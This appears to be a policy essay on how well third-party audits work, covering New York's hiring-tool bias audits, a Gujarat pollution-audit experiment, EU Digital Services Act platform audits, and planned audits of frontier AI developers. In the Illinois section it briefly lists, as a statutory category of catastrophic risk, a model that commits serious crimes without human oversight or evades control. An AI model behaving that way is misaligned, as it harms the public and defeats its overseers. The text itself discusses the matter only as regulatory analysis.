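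The largest set of paired scores comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), for which two researchers independently scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators each. They agreed on 89.4% of the scores, up from 85.2% in the 2023 edition. That is a good result for single indicators, but if agreement on each were independent, two scorers would agree on every indicator in a set of 14 only about 21% of the time. The agreed scores later rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, after the companies responded with clarifications and new information.

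These scorers belonged to the same team, worked from the same material and could discuss their disagreements. Commercial auditors work for rival firms, see whatever evidence each client supplies, and may want the client to hire them again. They would probably agree less often than the Index's scorers, unless pressure to please clients led them all to the same favourable answer.

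## Who decides what is audited, with what data and by whom

Two auditors who receive the same file may well agree about it, but someone must first decide what the file contains. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law covers its hiring software, chooses and pays the auditor, and supplies the data, which often come from the software's vendor. An auditor can apply every criterion correctly and still publish a misleading result if the employer makes these choices to suit itself.

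Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied these choices in *Auditing Work*. They invited 42 auditors and other experts on the New York law and interviewed 16 of them between July and December 2023. Some auditors with published audits did not take part, and some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

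### How an employer can place its own tool outside the law

Groves and colleagues knew of no tool on the market that fully replaces human discretion, so whether Local Law 144 covers a tool depends on the words "substantially assist". As *Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, explains, the city's rules recognise three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone, such as a score or ranking.
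- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

A weight is a number, so an auditor could verify it from the employer's written procedure. But it describes the procedure, not the software. Suppose a hospital hiring nurses gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and references 30% each. The law covers the tool because the score has more weight than any other criterion. A second hospital uses the same software but gives 35% to the score, 35% to the interview and 30% to references. The second hospital needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

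Stated weights can also be a poor guide to influence. A third hospital might give the tool's score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%, each marked out of 100. Interview and reference marks typically vary by about 5 points between candidates, while the tool's scores vary by about 20. After weighting, the tool's score moves a candidate's total by about 6 points, the interview by 2 and references by 1.5. If the three are unrelated, the tool accounts for about 85% of the variation in the totals, yet the hospital can truthfully state that it gives interviews more weight.

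Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. When the city consulted on its rules, civil society groups warned that employers would use "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the definition "creates huge loopholes". The definition also excludes software whose weights a person has set by hand, even if they did so to discriminate.

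Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, so the law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking. An auditor could verify that from the software, and employers would have much less room to dispute whether a tool is covered. But the broader definition would include tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. It would also remove one of the few useful incentives in the present rule, because employers could no longer avoid the audit by relying less on software.

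### What a missing audit proves

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

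Even the audit rate of about 5% is probably too high for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample from a pool of 511 employers, to which they had added employers identified in a pilot study. The pilot had found 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were in the pool, one would expect about 11 of them in the sample, which is more than half of the 18 with audits.

Wright and colleagues found no evidence of compliance for 95% of the employers, but they show that nobody can tell whether these employers broke the law. Outsiders lack the information to determine whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences.

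| Why a searcher might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
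| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably not |

The number of employers with covered tools is unknown. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had such a tool, but 9% if 200 did. The 18 may also include an employer that the law does not cover, because one posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law has had some effect that a count of audits would not show.

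The audits that employers post may also overrepresent good results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 80% of the employers with good results publish them and 10% of those with bad results do, the public will see 40 good audits and 5 bad ones. Even if every published figure is correct, a reader would conclude that 89% of tools meet the threshold when 50% do.

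Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. A low published ratio is evidence that a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the New York law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying the maximum faces an expected cost of less than $5,500 a year.

### Who controls the data

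The law makes employers responsible for the audit partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. But vendors often hold the data, and they worry about exposing trade secrets or sensitive information. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

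One interviewee described some clients as "frugal" with data because they gave full access only after the first results suggested a problem. This can hide bias, because an auditor whose first small sample happened to look fine might never see the rest. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the national population. If an employer makes the same assumption about the people it selects, the impact ratio is 1.0 whatever the tool does.

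Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing a sample. One told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city's guidance hardly mentions sampling. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women over the long run, and 100 of each apply every month. Chance typically moves the monthly gap by about 7 percentage points in either direction. In the most favourable of twelve months, women will usually be selected at about the same rate as men, so an audit of that month alone would report a ratio near 1 for a tool whose true ratio is 0.8.

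A good criterion could prevent this trick by requiring the auditor to include every applicant from a fixed period and to reconcile the total with the employer's recruitment records. The auditor would still need access to those records and the vendor's cooperation. Groves and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider extending audit duties to vendors, and have a regulator keep all the audits in one place.

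### Who counts as an auditor

Between them, the interviewees did four jobs. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by organising their data. Some carried out the audit and wrote the report. Others advised companies on reducing bias, and two offered to certify that an audit had been done properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Some of those who prepared companies refused to be called auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice.

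Others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. One said that working closely with clients on their data had made a better audit possible, which is plausible if the audit would otherwise have relied on bad data. But an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason not to upset that client, and two interviewees said that advisory work was more lucrative than helping with the audit. Interviewees also noted that American law bars auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the same client.

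New York's rules on independence are narrower. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an article by a firm that sells these audits, explains that the rules disqualify auditors who helped develop the tool, worked for the employer or vendor, or had a financial interest in either. These conditions are fairly easy to verify, but they do not cover competence, so in theory anyone who meets them can claim to be an auditor. DCI recommends psychologists who specialise in hiring, a profession that it employs, and argues that deep knowledge of AI is not meaningfully relevant to the work. Some early audits did not meet even the existing conditions in any ordinary sense, because employers had another department do them and called it independent.

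### Opinion shopping

Precise public criteria make it harder for a client to shop for a lenient opinion, because readers can see when an auditor has applied the wrong threshold. But the client can still look for an auditor who accepts doubtful data, checks very little or makes up the result, and readers of the published report can't easily tell.

Neither Groves and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues document a New York employer changing auditors to get a better ratio. Employers may not need to, since the law sets no passing score and an unpublished audit is hard to detect. The best evidence on opinion shopping comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where the criteria were very clearly defined.

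### False passes in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports the readings to the state's pollution board. Each pollutant has a numerical limit. The board certifies the auditors and can remove those who file false reports, and no auditor may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The written rules therefore include several of the features that Lam and colleagues want for AI audits, although the auditors report to the regulator and not to the public.

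*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how well the scheme worked. Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four changes:

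1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

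Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
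|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passes over colleges' passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system. Since these firms could report accurately when they had a reason to, incompetence or confusion about the limits is a poor explanation for the false passes.

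The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would be less effective if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency.

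The result counts against relying on precise criteria alone, but it also shows why precision is valuable. The colleges could expose false reports because a second person can repeat a pollution reading. They would have had much more trouble proving that an auditor was wrong to call a plant "responsibly managed". A regulator also doesn't have to repeat every reading. If an auditor files false reports on 15 plants and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none is revisited is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

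The Gujarat study is still an imperfect guide to New York. The pollution board could punish plants severely for bad readings, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them. A New York employer faces no penalty under Local Law 144 for a low ratio, so its auditor has less reason to lie. Audits of hiring software are also harder to repeat independently, because an inspector can sample a chimney without the owner's data, but anyone recalculating an impact ratio needs the applicants' records from the employer or vendor.

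### Enforcement in 2026

New York City had done little checking of this kind by the end of 2025, when the state Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period the Comptroller reviewed, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department asks people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants seldom know what software an employer used or how much weight its score had. Even the trained students at Cornell often clicked through 17 or more web pages without finding what they were looking for.

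The department became much more active in 2026. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and a judgment against an employment agency that included over $2.2 million in penalties for charging job seekers illegal fees. A new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

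These cases arose under other laws and were easier to start from a complaint, because a worker can see a fee or a missing payment, while a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. But the department has now stated an interest in hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws, shortly before the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI on 5 October. In November, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to inventory their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

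A bill introduced in the City Council in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal. The portal would help applicants who already suspect a violation, but it would not reveal employers that had quietly decided their tools were exempt. To find such employers, officials would have to pick employers at random, including those that had posted nothing, and ask how they use the software. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas in the department's consumer protection work. If that power extends to hiring tools, the department could demand the weights and applicant records behind an employer's claim to be exempt and recalculate the ratios itself.

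## European platform audits under broad legal duties

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors answer much broader questions than in New York's bias audits, which depend on one ratio. For example, they assess whether a social network's measures against risks to public health or civic debate are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each of these services must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report.

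The rules now also cover an AI chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to the list as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audited period starts four months after such a decision, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first audit report should be ready by about the end of 2027.

### How the rules turn a duty into an opinion

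*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure for European platform audits. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, with reasonable assurance (the higher level of assurance).

Before starting, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each duty. That risk depends on how likely the service is to break the rule (inherent risk), how likely the platform's own controls are to miss an error (control risk) and how likely the auditor is to miss it too (detection risk). Financial auditors often multiply the three, although the regulation prescribes no formula. If the first two are 40% and 50%, an auditor who accepts a 5% overall risk must do enough work to bring detection risk down to 25%. The auditor can make these estimates for a duty to publish a report by a certain date, but for a duty to reduce risks effectively, the auditor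 must first decide what would count as a breach.

The platform largely makes that decision. It gives the auditor the "benchmarks" it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on them. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that Facebook's benchmark for "timely" is 72 hours. The auditor then examines the platform's controls and records, but has to test the algorithms only if there are reasonable doubts about compliance or the auditor thinks a test is necessary.

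There are three possible conclusions on a duty:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about a benchmark or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach any of these must explain why, which amounts to the disclaimer that financial auditors use.

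Under the regulation's preamble, the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if a platform complied according to its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark. Read literally, this means Facebook could pass with a 72-hour limit that its auditor considers too long.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors typically reach about 60 conclusions on a platform. If each had an independent 6% chance of being negative, only about 2% of platforms would avoid a negative overall opinion. A reader therefore learns little from the overall opinion and has to look at the conclusions on individual duties.

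### A contact point and a duty to mitigate risk

Article 11 of the DSA requires a platform to name a single point of contact for public authorities. An auditor can observe whether it has done so, and the words of the law are already a usable criterion. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health.

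KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 audit reports that services published in 2025. KPMG also audits some of these services. The table converts the analysis's percentages into numbers of services.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities (11.1) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
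| Give users a rapid and user-friendly way to make contact (12.1) | 19 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Take reasonable and effective measures against systemic risks (35.1) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (16.5; 21 services) | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* reports that services also did well on the contact point requirement in the first round. Auditors added comments more often where the law includes a word like "user-friendly". The pattern also appears in the rules on systemic risk, where 20 of the 23 services received a positive conclusion without comments for keeping the documents behind their risk assessments.

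But auditors reached more negative conclusions about the duty to notify people than about any other, and notification is much easier to check than mitigation. Platforms may be worse at notification. Another likely reason is that an auditor can prove from a log that a notice was late or left out the user's options, while a doubt about whether a safety measure works is more likely to become a comment than a negative conclusion.

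### What auditors took as the criterion for mitigation

The Commission's regulation requires auditors to assess whether mitigation measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed each risk before and after introducing the measures. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that most auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure.

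The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of the DSA into its report as the "audit criteria" and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no place where it interpreted the law in substance. Other companies divide the work similarly. In the 2025 audit report on its app store, Google takes responsibility for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks", and Zalando, a fashion retailer, accepts much the same role in its second audit.

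EY inspected the criteria and reasons behind YouTube's scores for the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scores themselves. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. This is a large exclusion because much of the concern about these services is about what their algorithms recommend.

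Auditors also avoided setting thresholds. Platforms must assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. According to Albert, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. The auditors could make all three recommendations without deciding that a particular feature should have been assessed.

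FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, reached negative conclusions because X had not properly analysed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document. FTI also objected that X had counted its policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy also created risks.

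| Audit | What the auditor examined on systemic risk | Conclusion on mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2024 (EY) | The company's documented process, scores and reasons | Positive or positive with comments |
| Facebook, 2024 (EY) | Withheld judgement during a Commission investigation | None |
| TikTok, 2024 (KPMG) | Withheld judgement during a Commission investigation | None |
| X, 2024 (FTI) | Whether X had analysed the factors the DSA lists, and both effects of its policy on borderline posts | Negative |
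| X, 2025 (BDO) | Withheld judgement during a Commission investigation | None |

### How the firms compare

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted the conclusions in all 19 first-round reports and sorted them into "in compliance", "partly compliant" and "not compliant". The regulation has no partial compliance, and YouTube's 2024 audit report (Google, 2024) labels it "negative – except for". If all the "partly compliant" conclusions are counted as negative, 11% of the conclusions auditors reached were negative, based on Zornetta's figures. This matches KPMG's figure for the same year. The next table also counts partly compliant conclusions as negative and groups the results by auditor.

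| Auditor | Services | Conclusions reached | Share negative | Withheld because of an investigation | Withheld for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 620 | 6% | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 213 | 21% | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 204 | 21% | 25 | 0 |
| FTI | 1 (X) | 81 | 11% | 0 | 2 |
| Holistic AI | 1 (Wikipedia) | 77 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

FTI's share of negative conclusions across all duties was about half that of Deloitte or KPMG, although its conclusions on systemic risk have given it a reputation as the toughest auditor. Each service had only one auditor, so nobody can tell whether negative conclusions reflect a strict firm or a badly run platform. Half of EY's ten audits were of Google services, which probably share many procedures.

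Some of the differences come from the auditors. Deloitte accounts for 55 of the 57 conclusions that firms withheld for reasons other than an investigation, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) explains part of this. Platforms must cooperate with out-of-court bodies that settle users' disputes, but the Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies, so nobody could test whether platforms were cooperating. Deloitte, Zalando's auditor, gave a disclaimer, while other auditors either left the duty out of the audit or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could.

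Auditors also disagreed about overall opinions. In 2025, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, even though none of its conclusions on individual duties was negative. EY faced the same problem in its audits of Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. BDO's choice is hard to explain because, under the regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative.

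Even specialists differ on how many first-round audits ended in a negative overall opinion. KPMG's 2026 study reports 16 of 19 (84%), while Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports 18 of 19.

### Silence during investigations

Many of the withheld conclusions follow guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group says auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their main risk duties for this reason. For Facebook, this affected 14 duties, including the protection of minors.

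The auditors say they skipped these duties because the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that nothing in the DSA expressly allows auditors to do this, and that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook.

Holznagel has the better argument, because someone else might always hold contrary evidence and auditors undertake to give reasonable assurance, not certainty. But auditors have some reason to fear being contradicted. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission accused X in preliminary charges of failing to do so.

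Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In 2024, the company's auditor withheld conclusions on 19 duties, including risk assessment and mitigation, so readers could get no warning about them from the audit.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and its possible disagreement with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold such conclusions. The sequence looks like opinion shopping, but it does not prove X's motive, and the DSA allows platforms to change auditors. Of the other original 19 services,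 only AliExpress changed auditors. A later audit report that Zornetta cites suggests it moved from KPMG to FTI, which a company trying to avoid conclusions would be unlikely to choose.

### From the 2024 reports to the latest round

Results improved between the first two rounds, according to KPMG.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

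These percentages leave out withheld conclusions, so the figures improve when an auditor withholds a conclusion instead of giving a negative one. X's change of auditor had only a small effect of this kind, since FTI's nine negatives were about 7% of the total in 2024. The 2025 figures also include four services that had no audit the year before. KPMG attributes much of the progress to platforms setting up processes they had lacked. This is plausible, but better paperwork would produce the same improvement even if users were no safer.

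Some individual results improved and others worsened. The share of negative conclusions on the duty to notify people who report illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia received no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025, from the same auditor. KPMG's counting method may exaggerate that change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG counted it once for every duty in the article.

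Companies had published only part of the 2026 round by the start of December. The clearest change so far is that most companies, according to Scott and Jahangir, now compare their practices with the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 on the DSA's duty to protect minors.

### Who should write the benchmarks

Critics object that the platforms set the standard for their own audits. Zornetta repeats a description of the benchmarks as an "answer key" that companies write for the people grading them. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook interprets this as seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours within the affected area. Holznagel calls this surprisingly generous to offenders.

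Among the auditors, KPMG's first study found that some benchmarks were not "unambiguous or testable", and Deloitte reports that platforms interpreted the same terms in different ways. A precise but lenient benchmark is easier to audit than a vague one, so auditors who ask only for testable benchmarks would be satisfied with Facebook's benchmark of seven infringements. A Commission official was more positive about the first round, telling MLex that auditors had worked "diligently" and that a "loose" industry standard was emerging.

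Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and explain their reading, and accepts that they would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered this option, but campaigners said that the setting did not stay on. EY's reports did not mention the problem, which an auditor who had thought about the purpose of the duty might have noticed.

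However, court decisions can be appealed, and litigants usually cannot choose their judge the way platforms choose their auditor. The benchmarks are at least published under the present system, so a regulator who thinks 72 hours is too long can dispute that specific figure.

FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can support a negative conclusion under a broad duty more easily than a positive one. Most of FTI's objections concerned something missing, such as a document that X could not produce or a factor that X had not analysed. Another auditor could verify these gaps, and they support a negative conclusion because a platform that never examined its recommendation system cannot have assessed its risks properly. But a platform can complete every step and still choose measures that do not work, so an auditor who has checked only the steps lacks the evidence for a positive conclusion on effectiveness.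 Auditors still gave such conclusions to 17 of the 23 services in 2025. They would have been more accurate if they had reported that the platform followed a sound process and separately described any evidence that risks had fallen.

Auditors can also judge a broad duty against the guidelines on minors, which the regulator issued and which apply to every platform. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This conclusion required the auditor to weigh the company's reasons as well as identify a missing step. Readers can compare both positions with the guidelines, which are public and which neither party wrote. However, they cannot tell whether another firm would have reached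 the same conclusion, because only FTI audited Pornhub.

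## Audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have duties as broad as those of Europe's platforms, but the harms those duties are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Outcomes are therefore a poor basis for criteria. If a developer's practices carried a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, an auditor who looked only for catastrophes would still pass it 95% of the time. Drafters have to write criteria about what the developer does, or about what its models can do in tests.

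### What an Illinois auditor has to conclude

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois is the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the only one of the three to require a yearly independent audit. The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An auditor can verify the number of operations from the developer's records. But a model trained with slightly less computing power could be just as dangerous, and the law would not count it as a frontier model.

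Each developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, its own account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the framework must describe the developer's approach to setting them and to nine other matters, such as protecting unreleased models from theft.

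The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section of the law that contains these duties
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to run them
- the audit's methods and evidence, the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest

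The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The list does not require an opinion on whether the models are safe or the framework is good enough.

The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose a developer kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework. It published one document a week late, and it released one model before it finished testing whether the model could help with biological weapons. An auditor who counts commitments would report 95% compliance, while one who considers the consequences would report a serious failure. The Act also doesn't specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and those standards allow both.

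The audit's scope is also unclear on incident reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different section, so on a literal reading the auditor need not check it. However, the Act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, so the drafters may have expected Illinois auditors to cover it.

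The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, without redactions, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Security is a good reason for these restrictions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a study that found third parties had caused 247 security incidents at public companies over two decades. However, an auditor who can't keep copies can't pass them to a second auditor, which makes it harder to find out whether the two would reach the same conclusion.

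The public gets a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General, who alone enforces the law, may also receive a redacted version. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

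The White House Accord will produce auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the accord's standards, which include independent audits, as voluntary.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the White House published in December:

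| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to convene independent board members who will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

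An outsider with access to the company's records could check most of these on the day, but they establish very little. A signed contract doesn't show that an audit has taken place, and Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company can also "aim" to hold a meeting without holding one.

Oddly, each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. This order could be useful if the auditor reads a draft and tells the company which standards can't be checked. But an auditor who helps decide how strict the standards are will later be judging its own work. The company also chooses its auditor before either of them knows how demanding the audit will be. It would be sensible to let the auditor comment on whether a standard can be checked and have someone else decide how strict it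 should be.

Four weeks is a short time in which to find a suitable firm. Homewood and colleagues compare the candidates and find that the four biggest accounting firms know a great deal about compliance but little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. They suggest combining the two. (One of the organisations behind their paper is METR itself.)

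Audit firms are already asking for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) discusses what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord, and discloses that Schellman sells the kind of AI assurance under discussion. EY, which audits Facebook and YouTube under the European rules, has published advice for company boards in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). All of these firms could gain from stricter audit requirements, but they may still be right about careless competitors, since cheap audits produced false passes in Gujarat.

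### Marking developers against their own promises

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Illinois requires something close to a compliance review. By May 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission outside compliance reviews.

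A review that checks only compliance favors developers that make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, and misses one model out of ten. Another promises that it "may test models where appropriate", and tests none. The first has broken its framework and the second has complied fully, although the second is almost certainly taking greater risks. European platforms can likewise make compliance easier by choosing lenient benchmarks, but those benchmarks at least interpret a duty that lawmakers wrote, while much of a safety framework is not based on any legal duty.

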